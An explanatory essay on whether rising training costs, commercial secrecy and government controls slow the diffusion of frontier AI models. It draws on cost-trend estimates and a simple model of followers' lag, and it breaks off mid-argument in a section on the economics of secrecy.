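# How rising training costs and secrecy could slow the spread of frontier AI

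## What the spread of frontier AI means and why it might slow

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached by a given date. A few companies train such models. Everyone else, including universities, smaller firms and most governments, gets these capabilities by buying access, downloading what a developer chooses to release, or working out how to build something similar. How long that takes affects who can study the most capable systems, who can compete with the companies that make them, and how many people could misuse them.

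Some argue that frontier AI will take longer to spread because training costs are rising, developers have more to lose by explaining their methods, and governments increasingly treat the technology as a security asset. But models that anyone can download have so far followed the frontier fairly closely. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of using one word for several different things.

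### Models, weights and compute

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts what comes next in a text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a program runs a very large amount of text through the function, compares each prediction with the text that actually followed, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The final numbers, called the model's weights, hold what it has learned. Further training on smaller, more selective data makes the model able to work as an assistant or write code.

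GPT-3, a model that the American company OpenAI made public in May 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, so the whole model fits on an external hard drive. Running it takes more hardware. A leading AI chip of 2022 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take five chips just to hold the weights.

Producing the weights is the expensive part. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers run thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to perform these operations. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields from a given amount of compute, and it rises as methods improve.

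A developer can let outsiders download a model's weights, which makes it open-weight, or keep them private, which makes it closed-weight. Most developers of closed-weight models sell hosted access, meaning customers send requests over the internet to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. Companies also host open-weight models for customers who would rather not run their own, but those customers could leave the host and keep using the same model.

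### Diffusion and adoption

In research on AI policy, diffusion often means that an actor acquires an artifact of AI research and development, such as a trained model, a dataset, a piece of code or an insight about algorithms. An economist who writes about the diffusion of the tractor usually means the growing share of farms that use one. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 series of posts that Ben Cottier wrote on a fellowship at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, sets out the AI policy definition. The artifact need not be the original copy, so a company that trains its own equivalent of GPT-3 counts. The introduction lists theft and leaks among the routes, along with open publication and replication.

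The tractor sense is better called adoption, meaning the uptake of a product by users. For tractors the two senses hardly differ, since a farmer who adopts one also owns it and can take it apart. With a hosted model, one can increase while the other decreases, and a government may want that. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, issued new limits on remote use of advanced chips. In the same press release, it described the United States as committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" (BIS, 2026).

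### Four things an outsider may have

An outsider can get hold of four things: use of a hosted model, the weights, the know-how, and the means to train an equally capable model.

Using a hosted model requires the least from users, who need neither chips nor engineers, but it also gives them the least control. The company that runs the model sets the price and the limits, and it can refuse requests, replace one version with another, or close the account.

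An outsider who has a model's weights can run the model in private, study its internals, train it further and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take the weights back. But the outsider is no closer to making the next model unless they also understand how the developer made this one.

Know-how covers methods, data preparation, training code, the settings that work, and the experience of engineers who have watched large training runs fail. Only some of it can be conveyed in a paper. In the Rethink Priorities series, Cottier estimated that a team needed at least two years of collective experience with billion-parameter models to build something like GPT-3. He also estimated that a single published insight, a 2022 finding on how to balance model size against the amount of training text, cut the compute needed for a given performance roughly threefold. Sometimes it helps just to know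 that an approach works. Cottier thought Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, and mainly lacked the insight that it would be so useful.

Training an equal model takes chips, electricity, data, staff and the money to pay for them. An outsider can rent chips instead of buying them, but the owner can then cut off access, much as with a hosted model. The American rule of November 2026 concerns such rentals. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries.

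Three cases show how far these possessions come apart.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, passed one billion weekly users in August 2026, by the company's own count as reported in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. In early December it had more than 1.2 billion, and over 100 million people were paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). As adoption this is enormous. As diffusion it is close to nothing, because none of these people has received a weight, a dataset or a line of training code. What they can do depends on OpenAI's decisions. The company's personal agents, which it calls dots, came out in September, and until the December announcement subscribers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland could not use them, as Mediasat noted. (Hosted use can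 still feed diffusion indirectly. A rival can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation.)

In the second case, a developer releases a model's weights but withholds some or all of the recipe for training it. BLOOM, which an international research collaboration called BigScience released in 2022, is a mild example because its weights and training code were public but its final dataset was not. Other developers may publish only the weights. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to use the model. Rethink Priorities estimated that the computing cost of running BLOOM independently for a day, long enough to generate about 150 million English words, was $240, compared with $4,000 for the same quantity from GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service. Running BLOOM this way called for one very good computer science graduate and about three months of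 effort, but the work would not have taught that graduate how to train a successor.

In the third case, the method is public but few can afford to apply it. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and settings in a paper but did not release the weights. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate the model, reusing some of the published settings to save the cost of finding its own. It did not get enough chips and ended up with a much smaller model. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3's publication, every publicly known model of its class came from a company with machine-learning research among its main activities and more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with such a company. By contrast, he thought that hundreds to thousands of people could run one on their own set-up once weights were available. Estimates of how far such models had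 spread therefore differed by orders of magnitude, depending on whether one counted those who could run one or those who could make one.

### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in place, the case for slower diffusion goes as follows.

1. The cost of training a frontier model outgrows the budgets of most outsiders.
2. As the sums at stake get larger, developers have more reason to hide what they know.
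3. States add secrecy and licences of their own.
4. The other routes by which capabilities travel, such as open-weight releases, independent rediscovery, distillation, staff who change employers, and theft, do not make up for this.
5. So frontier capabilities reach outsiders later, in weaker form, or not at all.

Premise 4 is the most disputed, because developers of open-weight models have kept reproducing frontier capabilities after fairly short delays.

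Premise 1 is about the frontier. It would be false of any fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) describes two effects of this fall in cost. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model of a given performance. The performance effect is that every actor, including the leader, gets more performance for its budget. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) adds that cheaper development helps large investors in compute keep their leads by pushing the frontier forward. An outsider may therefore reach last year's level on schedule and be no closer to this year's. Whether that counts as slow diffusion depends on whether the concern is outsiders' absolute capability, as it might be for misuse, or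 their distance from the leader, as it would be for a competitor.

Premise 2 gives money as the motive for secrecy, but Cottier named several motives in the Rethink Priorities summary: keeping an advantage in capabilities, protecting commercial intellectual property, attracting less attention from regulators, and limiting the harm and embarrassment that misuse of a model could bring. The last two would push developers towards secrecy even if training were cheap. But researchers like to publish, and a company that lets them do so finds it easier to hire. Cottier was 70% confident that the motives for secrecy would outweigh those for openness and that the top three developers would on average become more closed.

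American policy in late 2026 fits premise 3 well for the chips used to train models but rather badly for model weights. The November rule tightened control over chips, but it also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had already said it would not enforce. That removed a licensing control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight.

Premises 1 and 2 also depend on each other, because outsiders can avoid a high training cost if the developer publishes the weights, and can train their own model if the weights are closed but training is cheap. Cottier concluded that expensive compute and unpublished weights had together hindered the spread of models like GPT-3, and that limiting diffusion would be harder if compute became less of an obstacle, even if the models stayed closed. Limiting diffusion would then depend more on information security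 and on keeping algorithms secret.

### Cottier's prediction of 2022

Cottier made an early, more guarded version of this argument as a caveat to his own findings. He expected future leading models to spread differently from GPT-3 for two reasons. First, he thought more closed publication would mean that fewer actors copied a leading model outright or released its weights. A larger share of diffusion would then come through incremental research, in which a developer modestly changes a known method and gets a comparable or better result. Second, he expected theft to become more attractive as models improved. He knew of no case so far, but thought the most capable hackers, including states, would eventually find it cheaper to steal a model than to replicate it. Only the first reason clearly implies slower spread. Theft would let a few actors with unusual skills get around the barriers in premises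 1 and 2, so it belongs with the routes in premise 4.

He predicted the reverse for models that only match GPT-3. Their spread would speed up because hardware would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and open-source training tools better, and because many of the developers who could then afford such a model would publish it for the usual reasons. The two predictions are compatible, since a fixed level of capability can get easier to reach while the frontier keeps advancing. This is roughly what the access and performance effects would produce.

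Cottier went further on cost in a later exchange with a reader. He expected that by 2030 the initial cost of a state-of-the-art model would be well out of reach for everyone except states and big technology companies, including heavily funded laboratories such as OpenAI. He stressed that he was unsure, since efficiency might improve faster than expected or the gains from further spending might not be worth it.

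The open releases of 2022 were partly a reaction to closed ones, by developers who said that outside researchers needed access. Cottier expected this reaction to last at least five years, until the end of 2027 or later, though he called the window somewhat arbitrary. He gave a 70% chance that throughout those five years at least one developer would be able to match the state of the art within a year and would want to spread it deliberately. After that, he thought this source of diffusion would more likely than not shrink substantially, either because the leaders had got too far ahead for anyone to replicate their work or because even the willing developers had decided that release was too dangerous. He had low to medium confidence in his forecasts about diffusion, since they generalised from nine case studies of one type of model. He guessed that if those cases proved unrepresentative, his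 probabilities would change by about 20 percentage points on average.

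## Training cost and the delay it imposes

Between 2020 and 2025, the cost of training a leading language model roughly tripled each year, and the highest public estimate for a single run was $500 million. Over the same years, matching any given model became much cheaper. How long outsiders take to match a leading model depends on both trends and on how much less they can spend than the leader.

### Putting a price on a training run

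Developers seldom publish what they spend on a model, so outsiders work it out from the hardware. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, did this for 41 models, each of which ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. (Cottier was by then at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.)

Their preferred method charges a run only for the value its hardware loses while the run lasts. It starts from the price of the chips, adds the servers and the network that connects them, and lets the total fall by about 28% a year, because newer chips keep offering more computing per dollar. The charge is then approximately

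start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the same depreciation in continuous form. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, sold for $15,000 in 2020. With its share of the server and network it comes to about $31,000, so a thousand hours of training uses up about $1,100 of its value. Electricity is extra. By this method GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, the highest figure in the sample.

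A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by what a cloud company charges to rent the chip. It gives figures about twice as high on average, probably because the largest developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 outright would cost $800 million. Across the sample, the purchase price is ten to a hundred times the amortised cost.

An outsider that can rent thousands of chips for a few months pays roughly the cloud price. If nobody has that many to spare, or a government forbids the rental, the outsider has to raise the full purchase price and hope to use the chips for years afterwards.

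On average, AI chips account for 44% of the amortised cost of a final training run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. These figures exclude staff. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of development, from early experiments to publication, for four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3). Pay for researchers and engineers, including their shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of that cost, hardware 47% to 64% and energy 2% to 6%. An outsider who got the hardware for free would still face about a third to a half of the cost. Energy is a small part of the total, but a developer may find it hard to get enough power in one place. Gemini Ultra needed about 35 megawatts, and if the trend up to 2023 continues, the most power-intensive run in 2028 would need a gigawatt.

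These cost estimates are rough. For a model trained on chips anyone can buy, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which puts GPT-4 between $12 million and $160 million. The cost of OPT-175B works out to $1.98 million from Meta's own logbook, compared with $700,000 by the amortised method and $1.5 million by the cloud method. The estimates also omit the cost of data-centre buildings and of acquiring data. The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the individual cost estimates because it hardly changes with the method or the assumed rate of depreciation.

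### Growth of 2.4x or 3.5x a year

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0x to 2.9x). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are growing 3.5x a year.

Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of models and starting date. The 2.4x figure covers every kind of AI system from late 2015 to the end of 2023, including some expensive early programs for playing games. On Epoch AI's list of estimates, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, cost $600,000, more than any language model before GPT-3. OpenAI Five, which played a video game, cost $4 million in December 2019, twice as much as GPT-3 five months later. These systems raise the early end of the trend and make it less steep. Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025,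 is the latest entry on the list and cost $500 million. Costs grew 2.4x a year from OpenAI Five to Grok 4, but 2.9x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

The 3.5x figure fits the trend for language models alone. Epoch AI estimates that their training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, and that AI chips have gained 1.49x in performance per dollar each year since 2023. Five divided by 1.49 is about 3.4, so spending had to grow at roughly that rate to pay for the extra operations. Google makes its own chips and does not sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to guess what they cost. When they left out the models trained on those chips, the growth rate rose from 2.4x to about 3x.

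Any of these rates is daunting for an outsider. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats cost growth of 2x to 3.5x a year as one of the main obstacles for countries that want their own frontier model.

### Has anyone spent a billion dollars on one run?

Cottier and colleagues projected that if training costs kept growing 2.4x a year, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Grok 4 was ahead of this trend, which implied a cost of only about $300 million by July 2025. At the same growth rate, the record would have passed $1 billion nine or ten months after Grok 4, around April 2026.

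In July 2026, the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. *The price of the frontier*, a chart on Poleg's personal site that follows Epoch's data, still put the record training cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars that month, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

Developers may have paused in scaling up training, or they may no longer publish enough for anyone to tell. Some evidence of a pause comes from Epoch AI, which estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Until then, each whole-numbered generation had used about 100 times more than the last. Epoch expected a return to the trend, "though perhaps not for long". But companies that treat training details as commercial secrets could have passed $1 billion without anyone outside knowing. Whether a model has passed that mark also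 depends on how its cost is estimated. Using cloud prices roughly doubles the estimates, and Grok 4 would already have cost about $1 billion by that method.

Predictions from inside the industry have been no better. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, expected someone to spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Epoch later estimated that the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released from its 2024 work cost about $500 million in total, so if anyone spent close to a billion on one run, it was probably not OpenAI.

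But company budgets have kept growing fast. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to *Anthropic's IPO filings* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, also roughly triple the year before, according to Epoch AI. These budgets are in the billions, while known training runs cost hundreds of millions, because the final run is a small part of what a developer spends.

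### The final run and the work behind it

Before a developer trains the model it will release, it tests ideas in smaller experiments, generates training data, and trains models that it never releases. This work took most of the research and development compute spending at three developers, according to estimates in Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual operations than of the spending.

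Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2, much lower than the factor of about ten implied by OpenAI's figures. Both could be right because they cover different work. The lower estimate covers the work towards one model and is based on evidence from GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's general use of computing. OpenAI's figures cover everything the company's researchers ran in a year, including work that may only be useful for later models. The cost of developing a frontier model from scratch is probably between the two.

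The estimated cost of DeepSeek-V3 depends heavily on whether research compute is counted. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released the model with open weights in December 2024 and put its training cost at $5.6 million. The company multiplied the chip-hours of the final training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour and left out earlier research and experiments. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, Z.ai or MiniMax, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. The smaller multiplier gives $7 million to $22 million. None of these figures includes salaries. Going by the usual ratio of purchase price to amortised cost, buying the chips would have cost at least tens of millions of dollars.

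Someone who already had the recipe, an experienced team and a supplier of rented chips could repeat the run for roughly $5.6 million. Entering the field costs more than that, but the figure is still useful because followers learn part of the recipe from others and may avoid much of the exploration.

Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers save compute by skipping experiments. If they do, final runs should take a larger share of their compute than at the frontier. This is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video model Hailuo 02. Leaving out the final runs of the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, though this understates the true share because the total still includes the Hailuo experiments. The data cover three companies and have wide error bars, so the saving from imitation could be large or close to nothing.

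Sales now cover more of the leading developers' experiments than they used to. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving customers cost $2.38 billion and brought in $16.29 billion. A year earlier, revenue had barely exceeded the cost of serving customers. A developer without such sales has to raise money for its experiments from investors or a government.

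### The falling cost of a fixed capability

An outsider content with last year's capabilities faces much lower training costs. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. Renting the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company called Mosaic claimed to get the same performance for a tenth of the price.

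Pilz and colleagues describe the fall in cost with two functions. Hardware turns an investment i into a number of operations b, so that b = f_h(i). Algorithms turn those operations into performance p, so that p = f_a(b), provided there is enough training data. Performance for a given investment is therefore

p = f_a(f_h(i))

and it rises over time because both functions improve. On a graph of performance against investment, the access effect moves the curve to the left and the performance effect moves it up, so they are two descriptions of one movement. An improvement that everyone can use therefore cannot help followers without also helping the leader.

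Estimates of how fast hardware gets cheaper agree fairly well. Performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or 1.4x a year, and the more recent figure is 1.49x. But the recent gains came in bursts. The performance bought by the average dollar spent on chips barely rose until mid-2024, then about doubled once Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up most new purchases, so a buyer who cannot get the newest generation misses that gain.

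Estimates of algorithmic progress are much further apart. For image classification, the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months up to 2022, which is 2.5x a year. For language models, estimates include about 3x a year, about 6x, and a range of 16x to 60x. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. An estimate based on the compute latecomers need to reproduce the leader's results includes whatever they learned from the leader, perhaps by training on its model's answers. That may be the right number for an imitator, but it is a poor measure of how fast the leader's own methods improve.

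With algorithms improving 3x a year and hardware 1.4x, the cost of a fixed capability falls 4.2x a year, or about 12-fold over 21 months. DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check on this estimate. At cloud prices, GPT-4's final training run would have cost something like $80 million, about 14 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's did 21 months later. If DeepSeek-V3 only matched the original GPT-4, its cost was about as expected. To the extent that it was better, algorithms improved faster than 3x a year.

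The price of using a model has been falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, owing to economic forces as well as better chips and algorithms. This makes hosted access cheaper but doesn't directly affect what an outsider would pay to train a model.

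### A simple model of the lag

Combining these rates gives an estimate of how long a follower needs to match the leader. The estimate below is an illustration and leaves out a lot.

Suppose a model's performance depends only on its effective compute, meaning the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. Algorithms improve at rate a and hardware at rate h, both on a logarithmic scale, so a 3x yearly improvement in algorithms means a = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and a 1.4x yearly improvement in hardware means h = ln 1.4 ≈ 0.34. The leader spends R times as much on a training run as the follower. The leader also keeps its methods secret, so the follower always uses algorithms that are d years old.

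On the day the leader finishes its model, the follower can afford less effective compute by a factor of R × e^(a·d). If the follower's budget stays the same, the effective compute it can buy grows by a factor of e^(a+h) each year. It reaches the leader's old level once this growth has made up the difference:

lag = (ln R + a·d) / (a + h)

At these rates, with a tenfold difference in spending and no secrecy, the lag is 2.30 / 1.44 years, or about 19 months (18 with Epoch's newer hardware figure of 1.49x). Because the lag depends on the logarithm of R, even huge differences in budget lead to moderate delays. A follower with half the leader's budget is 6 months behind, and one with a hundredth of it is a little over three years behind.

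Each year of secrecy adds about 9 months to the follower's lag, rather than the full 12, because cheaper hardware helps the follower even when its algorithms are out of date. If the leader's spending grows 2.4x a year while the follower's stays flat, the lag gets about 7 months longer every year. The follower still improves and would eventually reach any fixed level of capability, but it takes longer to match each new frontier model than the last.

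The results depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, as the following table shows. Hardware improves 1.4x a year in every row.

| Algorithmic efficiency grows by | Lag from a tenfold spending gap | Added by one year of secrecy | Added each year if only the leader's spending grows (2.4x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 19 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 6x a year | 13 months | 10 months | 5 months |
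| 16x a year | 9 months | 11 months | 3 months |
| 60x a year | 6 months | 11 months | 2 months |

As algorithmic progress speeds up, a leader's advantage depends less on outspending rivals and more on keeping its methods secret. When progress is 3x a year, outspending a rival tenfold gains the leader about twice as much time as hiding its methods for a year. At 10x a year the two gain equal time, and at faster rates secrecy gains more. If the highest estimates of algorithmic progress are right, rising training costs do little to explain slow diffusion, and any delay must come mostly from secrecy or restrictions on access.

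The faster rates in the bottom rows may partly reflect what followers learn from leaders. If so, effective secrecy would also slow the followers' own progress, and we couldn't simply add a year of secrecy to a delay calculated from the 60x-a-year rate, which comes from a fairly open period.

### How far to trust it

The model is most misleading for followers whose budgets grow. Suppose the follower's spending grows at a logarithmic rate f, and let R be the ratio of the leader's budget to the follower's on the day the leader finishes. The lag is then (ln R + a·d) / (a + h + f). If both budgets grow 2.4x a year and the leader always spends ten times as much as the follower, the lag is 12 months instead of 19 and does not get longer over time.

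This is probably closer to the truth than a flat budget for the leading Chinese and open-weight developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, but its tentative guess is that the overall gap between American and Chinese developers has not changed much over time. A flat budget better describes a university department that depends on fixed-size grants.

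It is also unclear which budgets R should compare. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about 35 times as much as MiniMax's in the year to September 2025, but its final training runs cost about 15 times as much as MiniMax's. In the basic model, with 3x algorithmic progress and a flat budget for the follower, the first ratio gives a lag of 30 months and the second gives 23. The right choice depends on how many experiments a follower can skip, which Denain and Wu could not establish. Comparing dollars can also mislead, because a developer that makes its own chips gets more compute for its money. Google used more than twice as much compute for Gemini Ultra as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but spent an estimated $30 million, compared with an estimated $40 million for GPT-4.

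Capability may not track compute closely. Grok 4 was the largest known training run, but Epoch AI thinks it was probably inefficient for its size. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering), may have taken ten times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, though Epoch calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess. With algorithms improving 3x a year, matching o1 with a tenth of its compute should take about two years. Yet DeepSeek and several other developers followed o1 within months, in some cases with several times less compute.

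One explanation is that algorithmic progress comes in jumps. Reasoning gave a much larger boost than most innovations, and once OpenAI had shown that it worked, other developers knew what to pursue. A steady rate of 3x or 6x a year averages over a few such jumps and many small gains. Followers can catch up far sooner than the formula implies when a big jump spreads quickly, but they would take longer than it implies if the leader kept one to itself.

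The model also assumes that the leader and followers benefit equally from every published method. It underestimates the lag if, as Epoch argues, some innovations save more compute the larger the training run, as the transformer did (the design behind modern language models). It overestimates the lag if followers can train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute severalfold. If it cut the gap to a third of its size, a lag of 19 months would fall to 10. Some delay would remain however much the follower learned or spent, because a new training run takes perhaps three months.

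Extra compute may also bring smaller and smaller gains. Pilz and colleagues point out that many applications can only improve so much. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. Diminishing returns make the wait less important, though they do not change the lag in the formula, which measures the time until the follower matches the effective compute the leader had. A user satisfied with a model that needs a third of the leader's effective compute waits 10 months rather than 19.

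On other tasks, a follower slightly short of a threshold could lack the capability altogether. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, such as how well a model predicts text, from capabilities, such as solving coding problems, and note that capabilities can appear abruptly even while performance improves smoothly. Where a task has neither a low ceiling nor a sharp threshold, the months in the table are a fair guide to how much an outsider is missing.

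Finally, the leaders may not be able to keep raising their spending. Some of the growth in compute has come from longer training runs, which have lengthened 1.4x a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. Chip supply is another constraint. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, half the rate at which training compute has grown since 2020, so frontier training cannot keep its pace indefinitely without taking a growing share of the total. Epoch AI notes that the whole industry would have to build faster for scaling to continue. But capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

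Despite these sums, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes, based on Anthropic's plans, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Reuters reports that Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in the coming years.

A slowdown in spending would not necessarily help followers. If the leader's spending levelled off while the followers' kept growing, the gap would close. But if everyone's spending levelled off at once, with the leader still ten times ahead, the modelled lag would rise from 12 months to 19, because growing budgets would no longer help followers catch up. The leader would also advance more slowly, so followers would wait longer for each new AI model but fall no further behind in effective compute.

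## Commercial secrecy

By the estimate in the previous section, a developer that keeps its methods secret for a year delays its followers by about nine more months, which is worth money to a company that sells its model. The second premise of the case for slower diffusion is that developers will hide more of what they know as more money is at stake. Since at least the 1960s, economists have studied why companies hide knowledge, mostly in industries that make physical goods. Their findings explain fairly well why AI developers prefer secrecy to patents, but give less support to the idea that high training costs cause the secrecy.

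### Selling an idea without giving it away

Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep from imitators. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why this share tends to be low when the innovation is information. Information costs very little to pass on, so anyone who buys a new method can resell it and compete with the seller. Buyers also can't tell what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

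Arrow thought that without legal protection, an inventor could keep an effective monopoly on information only by using it privately. He considered this wasteful, since others might make better use of the information. He also did not expect the monopoly to be complete, because productive use reveals at least part of the information and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Distributing a discovery freely would make the best use of it but would give nobody a financial reason to look for new ones.

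Hosted access avoids much of this problem because customers can try a model on their own work and judge the value of its answers without receiving the weights or learning how the developer trained it. Arrow's point about leakage still applies, since rivals can learn from the answers through distillation.

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 article, Teece asked why innovators so often lose the profit to someone else. The British company EMI introduced the CAT scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its lead to later entrants within six years, and had left the business by the eighth. Teece argues that the outcome depends largely on how hard the innovation is to copy and on who owns the complementary assets, which are the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, marketing and after-sales support. If copying is easy, the owners of those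 assets tend to get the profit.

Teece called an appropriability regime tight if the technology is relatively easy to protect, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. He called it loose if protection is almost impossible, as with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving optimisation problems. He thought tight regimes were the exception.

One of his tight cases resembles an open-weight model. Petrochemical companies license processes that depend on a catalyst. The licensee has the catalyst in its plant and could analyse it, but would not learn how to make more, because the catalyst works through its physical structure, and the manufacturing process can't be inferred from that structure. Someone who downloads a model's weights can likewise inspect every number without learning which data and methods produced them. However, anyone can copy the weights, whereas the licensee has to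 keep getting catalyst from the innovator.

### Why secrets suit training methods better than patents

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time in return for publishing how it works. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) reported how American manufacturers chose between patents and other forms of protection. In 1994, they asked the managers of 1,478 research laboratories for what percentage of recent innovations each form had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage.

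For new products, secrecy and lead time (being first to market) were about equal, at just over 50% of innovations each. Patents came last among the main mechanisms. For new production processes, secrecy ranked clearly first. Cohen and colleagues did not find this surprising, since outsiders rarely see a process. This also weakens patents, because a patent holder may never find out that a rival is using the process.

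Companies had also come to rely more on secrecy. In a comparable survey from 1983, secrecy was not among the top two ways of protecting new products in any of 33 industries, but in 1994 it was among the top two in 24 of them. Most managers who explained why they had decided against patenting a recent invention said that competitors could legally invent around a patent, and many objected to how much a patent application discloses.

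These figures come from manufacturers more than thirty years ago. They also count all innovations equally, so a form of protection that covers 10% of a company's innovations could cover most of their total value. But the reasons apply quite well to AI. A training method is a process that a developer uses inside its own data centres, and customers see only the resulting model. If the developer patented the method, rivals could read the patent and then either change a detail to get around it or use the method undetected.

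*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, adds two difficulties with patents that are specific to software. Patent offices may reject much AI research as too abstract, and they work slowly compared with the field. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all sought patents on techniques close to those behind language models, but the paper compares such patents to lottery tickets, which may be worth buying even though their expected value is low.

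Training a model is partly a craft, and much of it never gets written down. In the early years of genetic engineering, the underlying science was public, but the techniques spread slowly because newcomers had to learn them by working alongside the pioneers. A developer doesn't have to hide this kind of knowledge to keep it, as long as the people who have it stay.

*The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) notes that secrecy, unlike a patent, does not protect a firm when a second firm makes the same discovery. This matters in AI because rivals with similar skills work on similar problems. DeepSeek and others released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, even though OpenAI had not explained how to build one.

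Economists therefore disagree about how tight the regime is. Azoulay and colleagues tentatively call it tight, because developers have so many ways to keep knowledge secret or unwritten. Yet they doubt that secrecy will keep innovative firms out for long, and they expect the leaders' lasting advantage to come from complementary assets: computing infrastructure, the capacity to serve customers, safety procedures, influence over benchmarks, private data, and the data that users generate. A newsletter essay, Forward Future's *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left*, calls the regime weak because models are hard to protect and easy to learn from, and predicts that the profit will go to whoever controls the bottlenecks, such as chips and data centres.

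Under both views, a secret method can give its developer a lead of some months, and neither view depends on secrecy keeping a capability exclusive for many years.

### Whether higher costs cause secrecy

Once a developer has finished a model, its cost has no bearing on whether to publish how it was built, because that money is gone either way. Publishing can affect only future income. Suppose the developer's lead over rivals brings in an extra $200 million a month, after the cost of serving customers and compared with what it would earn if rivals had an equally good model. If a year of secrecy prolongs that lead by nine months, the secrecy is worth about $1.8 billion, whether the model cost $10 million or $1 billion.

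Cost matters earlier, when someone has to decide whether to pay for the training run. An investor will only do so if the expected lead is long enough to recover the money:

months of lead needed = cost of the model ÷ extra margin per month

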